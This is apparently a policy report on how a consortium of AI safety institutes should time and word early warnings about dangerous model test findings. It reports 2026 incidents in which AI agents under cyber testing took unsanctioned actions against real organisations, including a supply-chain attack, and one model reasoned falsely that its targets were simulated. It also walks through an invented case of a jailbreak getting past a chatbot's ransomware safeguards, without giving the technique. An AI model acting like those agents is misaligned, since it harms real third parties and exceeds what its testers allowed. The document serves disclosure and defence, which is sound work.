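This was a good early notice, particularly from a government office reporting its own mistake, but it gave no date for the institute's next findings or for METR's review. The institute also did not report having warned other testers before 4 August. It described its set-up as common practice, so others may have been running the same risk that week.

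Another case that summer shows the value of such a warning. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* reports that Anthropic started a review on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and only then found three similar incidents of its own, the earliest from April. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

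But UK AISI's evaluation began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, with internet access still switched on. The institute later acknowledged it had been too slow to reconsider that risk. Describing what went wrong may therefore not be enough, so a notice should also include instructions for other testers, such as "switch off internet access in cyber tests until you have live monitoring".

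The institute did not name the software project or the student who had spotted the activity (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). Reuters named both 16 days later, in a story that Carrier Management (2026) carried. The institute was right to leave out a private person's name, but a consortium should expect reporters to find such people, and should warn the person before it publishes.

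### What changed after the first report

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI made the three changes it had promised in August and could resume most testing. A notice that lists specific commitments lets readers check later whether they were kept.

On 23 October UK AISI (2026) called the August report "a first step" and published an investigation into why the models had acted as they did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), released the same day, also counts nine of 43 runs, so the August figures seem to have held up. As of 26 October, METR's review had not appeared on UK AISI's blog.

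The later work did change how readers might interpret the figures. In August, a reader who saw that one model had taken 17 of the 19 actions might have concluded that the problem was mostly Anthropic's. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found the problems particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but found similar results in models from other companies.

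They also found that, in re-creations of the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. These findings are more worrying than the uncertainty the institute had expressed in August. If the institute had published nothing until October, the public would have had a better explanation, but other testers would have gone almost three months without a warning.

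### Legal deadlines and a proposal for early warning

Laws on reporting AI incidents set deadlines mainly for developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines by type of harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

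A consortium can't rely on these laws to warn the public. The reports go to officials, who don't have to publish them. The laws also mainly cover incidents, so a test showing that a model *could* break into a hospital would usually not count. Even the UK incident would probably fall outside California's definition, which mostly requires injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer.

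*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a United States clearing house for evidence of dangerous AI capabilities that are useful for both protection and attack. The proposal is modelled partly on the reporting of software flaws. Whoever finds such evidence, usually a developer, would report it to a coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to government agencies and companies that can investigate further and prepare defences. Some reports would be voluntary and others could be compulsory.

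This system's main advantage is that it can start before anyone has been hurt. Its main weakness for a consortium is that it depends on one government. If the coordinator were American, Kenya's hospitals might hear of a danger only if the US government chose to tell them. Private reports also can't reach thousands of organisations at once, whereas a public notice can.

### Comparing false alarms with delay

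A warning makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the likely cost of a false alarm. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *D* the cost of waiting for the full review if it is, and *F* the cost of warning people if it is not. Warning now is better than waiting if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which means that *p* has to be above *F* / (*F* + *D*).

The figures below are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. A false alarm would cost £2 million, mostly in staff time at hospitals that bring forward their updates. If the danger is real, waiting four weeks would cost £20 million, building up evenly over that time. The testers could also spend two days having another institute read a log, which would catch four in five false findings and reject no real ones. The full review would catch every false finding.

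| Illustrative case | Warn today | Check for two days, then warn | Wait four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | £1.0m | £0.9m | £10m |
| Harm under way, so delay costs £200m | £1.0m | £7.3m | £100m |
| Expensive precautions, so a false alarm costs £20m | £10m | £2.7m | £10m |

In the first case, a two-day check is slightly better than an immediate warning, and both are far better than waiting four weeks. Warning immediately would still be better than waiting four weeks if the chance of a real danger were only 10%. If harm is already under way, the two-day delay does more harm than the check prevents. If the precaution is drastic, such as disconnecting hospital equipment, the check is clearly worth the delay.

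The example leaves out two drawbacks of warning early. A warning can help attackers, which reduces the benefit of issuing it early. False alarms also reduce trust. If a tenth of the remaining recipients stopped listening after each false alarm, only 59% would still be listening after five. But a consortium that stayed silent about a real danger would also lose trust, and probably more.

If nobody can act on the warning, *D* is close to zero and the notice has only downsides. A notice therefore needs to identify at least one useful step somebody can take.

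### When to issue a notice and who decides

The consortium should issue a public notice if it meets three conditions:

- **Someone has checked the finding.** A reader from another institute has confirmed it at the "observed" level.
- **The danger can reach people soon.** Somebody is already using the capability to cause harm, or the model is public or will be before the review ends.
- **People can protect themselves.** At least one group can take a useful step before the full report comes out.

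When harm is under way, the consortium can issue the notice before it finishes the first check, as long as it labels the finding unchecked. Full replication can come after the notice in every case.

An unreleased model will rarely meet the second condition unless someone steals it. The consortium can then send a private notice to the ten institutes and to the defenders who need to prepare. If the danger comes from the testing itself, as it did in July, the consortium should notify other testers privately within one working day, without waiting for a count of what happened.

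Members need to delegate these decisions in advance to a duty group of three people. One should be able to read agent logs, and another should come from a computer-security team. The third is the signatory, who decides after hearing the other two. At least one of the three should be in a distant time zone. Nobody should serve on a case involving a developer from their own country.

Physicists have a similar arrangement. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's 2023 rules provide for a standing working group on low-latency (very fast) analysis. The LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA alert guide has explained the role of a "Rapid Response Team" since January 2025, according to its *Change Log*. A team with a rota and regular practice will act faster than a committee that first meets during an emergency.

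Any institute can ask for a notice, and the duty group should answer within 24 hours. If the group refuses, the register's keeper records the reason. The institute can still issue a warning in its own name, as long as it leaves out attack details and keeps its promises to the developer. This gives the most worried institute more influence than a vote would, but a mistaken warning can be withdrawn.

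The developer's right to ten working days for comments would defeat the purpose of an early notice. The agreement should instead give the developer four hours to point out factual errors, with no power to block or delay the notice. Anyone who has to clean up or repair something should be told first, as GitHub was, but the notice should not wait for them to finish if people are already at risk.

### What a notice should contain

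A notice should fit on one page and be clear to a hospital manager. It needs at least:

1. What the testers observed, how many times out of how many attempts, and what they have checked so far.
2. The name and exact version of the model, and whether the public can use it.
3. Who is at risk and what they should do now.
4. What the testers don't know, including whether anyone has been harmed.
5. Whether the developer accepts the finding, disputes it or has not replied.
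6. The dates of the next update and of the full report, with the entry number on the register.

The notice should leave out anything that would help someone repeat the attack. If naming the model would point attackers to a weakness that its developer can fix within days, the duty group can leave out the name and give a date for adding it. The group should rarely do this, because withholding the name puts other developers under suspicion and defenders may not know whether they use the affected model.

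The third item needs the most care. In August, UK AISI advised following basic security practice and being cautious about code from outsiders. That was sensible, but an organisation already doing both would have learned little about what to change. A specific instruction, such as "Install this update by Friday", would be more useful if such an update exists.

### The full report and retractions

Within five working days of the notice, the duty group publishes an update that confirms, changes or retracts the finding. The full report follows within 20 working days of the notice, or seven days if harm is under way. Accident investigators similarly publish preliminary reports while the main inquiry continues.

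If the full report is late, the keeper marks the notice as overdue but leaves it in force. If notices expired automatically, a hospital might drop its precautions just because a reviewer's illness had delayed the report. The timetable should also apply to findings that turn out to be wrong, so that other testers can learn what misled the institutes.

The duty group should retract a notice as soon as it thinks the finding is probably wrong, even if it can't yet explain the error. The retraction goes to everyone who received the notice and tells them which precautions they can undo. The original stays online, clearly marked, with one of these labels:

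- **Retracted:** the testers found a fault in the test, or no longer think the evidence supports the warning.
- **Revised:** the danger is real, but larger or smaller than the notice stated.
- **Resolved:** the danger was real, and a repair or other protection has dealt with it.

The consortium shouldn't mark a notice "retracted" when someone has fixed the danger, such as a developer repairing its model, because readers would think the original warning was a mistake.

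A retraction will not fully repair the damage to a developer that the consortium has wrongly named. Customers may already have left, and newspapers may give the correction less space than the warning. The duty group should therefore publish the retraction as prominently as the notice, include any account of the error the developer wants to give, and send the retraction to every journalist who received the notice.

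Each year the keeper should publish how many notices the consortium issued, confirmed, revised and retracted, and how many requests the duty group refused. An institute can't attach a calculated error rate to its first notice as LIGO does, but after some years these figures would give readers a rough one. Members could also use them to adjust the triggers. If half the notices turned out to be wrong, members should probably require more checking before issuing one. If they had issued many notices and never retracted one, they would probably be waiting too long.

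## A worked case from first result to publication

No consortium has yet applied rules like these to a dangerous finding, so the case below is invented, including the model, developer, dates and test results.

Ten institutes agree to test Model M, a chatbot that anyone can use on its developer's website. The weights are not public, and the developer's home country has no institute in the group. Institute A uses a technique that may get past the model's safeguards to word 50 requests for help with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It pays for ordinary access, so it doesn't need the developer's permission.

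The model helps with 41 of the 50 requests, or 82%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 90%. ISED describes this interval as the range of scores to expect from another set of similar questions. The formula for the interval fits this test because A sends 50 different requests once each. If A had sent five requests ten times each, the same formula would have made the result look more certain than it was.

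A counts partial help as a failure of the safeguards. Seah and colleagues used the same rule for malicious tasks in the Network's third exercise. The automated graders in that exercise tended to be more lenient than people, so here two people grade every answer without seeing the automated grade.

### The timeline

The dates ignore public holidays.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
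| 31 May | The register entry opens. A seals its requests, its scoring rules and a draft report with gaps for the numbers | Testing can start |
| 3 June | A runs the test | 41 failures in 50 |
| 7 June | A checks the scope, and a reader from another institute goes through the logs | The finding belongs to the consortium, and the failures are genuine |
| 8 June | A sends the developer ten requests that worked, with the model's answers | A 45-day embargo starts |
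| 10 June | One contact in each government receives a short notice | All ten know the kind of danger |
| 14 June | A submits the draft and logs to three reviewers | The four-week review starts |
| 18 June | The draft goes to all ten institutes and the developer | Comments are due by 1 July |
| 23 June | Institute B finishes its own test | 38 failures in 50 |
| 25 June | The duty group answers a request for an early public notice | Refused |
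| 1 July | Comments close, and the developer installs a first repair | A plans a retest |
| 5 July | A tests the repaired model with new requests | 9 failures in 40 |
| 6 July | The reviewers sort the details by hazard | The technique stays out of the public version |
| 7 July | The technical leads vote on the main claim | 8 to 2 in favour |
| 8–9 July | Institute C writes a dissent statement and A replies | Both go into the report |
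| 12 July | The signatory signs | The text is final |
| 16 July | The directors vote on the developer's request for 14 more days | 5 to 5, short of two-thirds |
| 23 July | The embargo ends | The report comes out |

The embargo is 45 days rather than 30 because the developer has to redesign the filter. The technique worked with many different wordings, so blocking a few phrases would not be enough. A and the outside reader decide whether a fix counts as a redesign, since a developer has a reason to call any repair one.

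B uses its own software and writes its own requests. B's interval is about 63% to 86%, which overlaps heavily with A's. If the true failure rate were the same in both tests, a gap of three or more would arise by chance about half the time. Models are also inconsistent from one attempt to the next. In the Network's third exercise, two models tried each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. Seah and colleagues report that one model had mixed results on 39 of the tasks and the other on 45.

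Finding a second institute should be feasible. Adan and colleagues report that Australia ran independent tests in the second and third exercises, and that France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests or variations in the third.

For the retest on 5 July, A writes 40 new requests because the developer can probably find the original 50 in its own server records. The new result, 9 failures in 40, has an interval of about 12% to 38%, so the repair has helped a lot but has not solved the problem.

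### The refused notice and the divided vote

The day after B's result, one institute asks for a public notice. The finding has passed its first check and the model is public, so two of the three conditions hold. The duty group refuses because only the developer can do anything specific about the flaw before 23 July. Companies should already be keeping backups, and there is no sign that criminals are using the technique. CERT/CC gives a similar reason for not announcing software flaws immediately when nobody appears to be exploiting them. The register's keeper records the refusal and the reasons.

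This is a close call. A warning might prompt companies that neglect their backups to act, but criminals would also learn from it which model to try while its safeguards were weakest. The institute that asked decides not to issue a warning in its own name.

Meanwhile, the public register shows the model's name, the type of test and the date the report is due. A reader might guess that a repair is under way, since other reports come out as soon as someone signs them. Project Zero discloses more. Willis (2025) announced in July 2025 that the team would publish the maker, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical details. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists, for example, a flaw in Apple's macOS reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The consortium's register does not reveal that the test found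 a flaw, because anyone with a chat window can start looking for a way past a model's safeguards.

The technical leads, who have all read the logs, vote on the claim that the safeguards fail on most ransomware requests worded this way. The two who vote against it object to the scoring. In 12 of A's 41 failures, the model gave only part of what the request asked for. Excluding those leaves 29 failures in 50, with an interval of about 44% to 71%, so the true rate could be below half.

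One of the two, Institute C, makes this argument in its dissent statement. It would change its mind if programmers could build working ransomware from most of the partial answers. Institute A replies that a criminal can ask again for the missing part. Both have a point, and readers who have both counts can choose between them.

The extension vote is also close. The developer has cooperated and made real progress, which CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats as a reason to consider more time. Half the directors agree. The others think the developer can finish the repair after publication, because the public version leaves out the technique.

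### What each audience receives

The public summary has four sentences:

> Safety institutes tested whether Model M, version 2.3, refuses to help with ransomware when users try to bypass its safeguards. The model gave full or partial help with 41 of 50 requests in the first test (95% interval 69% to 90%) and 38 of 50 in the second (63% to 86%). After a first repair on 1 July, it still helped with 9 of 40 new requests (12% to 38%). Eight of the ten institutes support the main finding. The other two doubt that partial help should count as a failure, and one of them explains why on page 4.

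The LIGO Scientific Collaboration similarly attaches a short text for the general public to every paper by the full collaboration. The first sentence of the summary in this case follows ISED's advice to make clear what kind of user a test represents. Without the word "deliberately", readers might think the model offers ransomware to four in five ordinary customers.

The ten governments receive this on 10 June:

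- the kind of danger, without the technique
- the kinds of organisation at risk
- the date the embargo ends
- the name of a person at Institute A who can answer questions

The technical leads can also read the full logs on A's computers. If the code the model wrote has recognisable features, national computer-emergency teams receive a description of them so they can update their detection tools.

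The developer receives more detail, starting on 8 June:

- ten requests that worked, with the model's full answers
- the model version, the settings and the time of each attempt
- the scoring rules
- the date the embargo ends
- the draft on 18 June, so that it can check the facts
- the final text on 20 July

The last item gives the developer three days to prepare its own statement. CERT/CC recommends sending a copy a few days before publication even to a software maker that has stopped replying.

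The public report marks the missing technique like this:

> The institutes withheld the attack method (140 words and three sample requests) because a reader could use it to repeat the attack within hours. The main finding depends on this material, but it did not make the testers more or less concerned than the published results suggest. No company or government asked for the cut. The institutes will vote on releasing the material once they have confirmed a fix, and no later than 21 January 2028.

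The institutes had planned to cut only two sample requests. On 6 July, a specialist who had not seen the full report worked out the technique in an afternoon from a third request in an appendix, so they cut that one too.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) offers a legal model for part of this wording. It lets developers redact the safety documents they have to publish. They must describe the character of each redaction and its justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The consortium's custodian could keep the full text for at least as long.

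### Changing one fact at a time

**The weights are public.** This affects the embargo most, because nobody can repair copies that have already been downloaded. The report comes out on 12 July, when the signatory signs it, but publication can be delayed by up to 14 days if named defenders need more time.

The developer may not know which companies run copies of the model. CERT/CC has the same problem with software that unknown firms have built into their products, and it favours short embargoes in such cases, partly because publication helps to identify those firms. The institutes would also review the withheld technique after a year instead of six months. The failure rate would be less informative, since people with the weights can train the safeguards away, so the report should concentrate on how good the model's ransomware is.

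**The finding leaks on day 30.** If somebody posts the technique online on 8 July, day 30 of the embargo, the institutes have two working days to publish, so the report comes out on 12 July instead of 23 July. They skip very little checking, because the technical leads have already voted and the signature was due that day anyway. The technique stays out of the report until the directors vote on it, since a government report would bring it to many more people than an obscure forum would.

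If the leak is only a rumour that Model M failed a test, the publication date stays the same. CERT/CC is stricter and treats an embargo as over once information about the flaw is public. It also advises against punishing suspected leakers, although everyone can still choose whom to work with in future. The consortium could follow that advice and tell a careless contact less next time.

**The developer asks for a veto.** The institutes refuse and leave all dates unchanged. They offer to publish the developer's objections, as CERT/CC does for software makers that dispute its assessments.

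The developer could still retaliate by closing the institutes' accounts. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. If the developer did this before B finished, the institutes would have to lower the evidence level from "replicated" to "measured" and explain why. If the model had been unreleased, the developer would probably have asked for the veto before testing, and the institutes would have declined the test and published a notice that they had done so.

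**If the developer's home institute is one of the two opposed,** it can't vote, so the result becomes 8 to 1 and the report still goes ahead. If the home institute is C, its dissent statement includes a note about the connection. Recusal could change the result of a closer vote. If the leads split 5 to 5 with the home institute against, the claim would fail, but without the home institute's vote it would pass 5 to 4.

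The home institute also loses its vote on the extension. If its director was one of the five in favour, the result becomes 4 to 5 and the request still fails.

**The second test fails to repeat the result.** Suppose B finds 6 failures in 50, with an interval of about 6% to 24%. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap between the two results. A immediately repeats its test with its original requests and new ones that use the same technique.

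If the model now refuses nearly all of them, the developer has probably fixed it since 3 June. The report then gives A's result as "measured" and credits the developer with the fix. The embargo ends early, and the report comes out once the review is complete.

If the model still helps A, the two institutes can exchange requests. If A's requests also work in B's software, the technique probably depends on wording that B did not use. The claim then has to be narrower, and the embargo is probably 30 days, since the developer may be able to block that wording. If A's requests don't work, the software or settings must differ. In the third exercise, changing the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference to success on hacking tasks, but a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate. The International Network for Advanced AI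 Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns in its document that two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, which could matter if A and B used different providers.

If A finds that its own scoring was wrong, it tells the developer and all ten governments the same day. The register then lists the report as "set aside", with the reason.

### A checklist for outsiders

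A journalist or member of parliament could answer most of these questions from the register and the published report. They can't confirm that the withheld passage is dangerous or find a test that nobody registered, and they have to trust the named reader on the question about the logs.

| Question | Where to look | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the entry open before testing started? | Register | Yes, three days before |
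| Did the testers fix their requests and scoring rules in advance? | Digital fingerprint of the sealed plan | Yes, on 31 May. The requests stay private, so the custodian has to confirm the match |
| Can a reader identify what they tested? | Methods section | Yes, from the version, provider, settings and dates, and a statement that the safeguards were on |
| Did someone outside Institute A read the logs? | List of reviewers | Yes, by 7 June |
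| Does the evidence match the claimed level? | Results of both tests | Yes. B used its own software and its own requests |
| Did the developer hear promptly? | Register | Yes, one working day after the log check |
| Did the report come out on time? | Register | Yes, on day 45, after a failed request for an extension |
| Did anyone ask for an early notice, and what was the answer? | Register | One request, refused with reasons |
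| Do the votes add up, and did anyone with a conflict of interest vote? | Voting record and list of interests | Ten votes on the main claim, with no home institute among them |
| Can readers see the disagreement? | First page and dissent statement | Yes, with A's reply beside it |
| Did the developer or a government change the text? | List of changes | The developer corrected two settings, and no government asked for a cut |
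| Does every redaction have a reason and a review date? | Marked passages | Yes, for the one redaction |
| Did the promised review take place? | Register, after 21 January 2028 | Not yet due |
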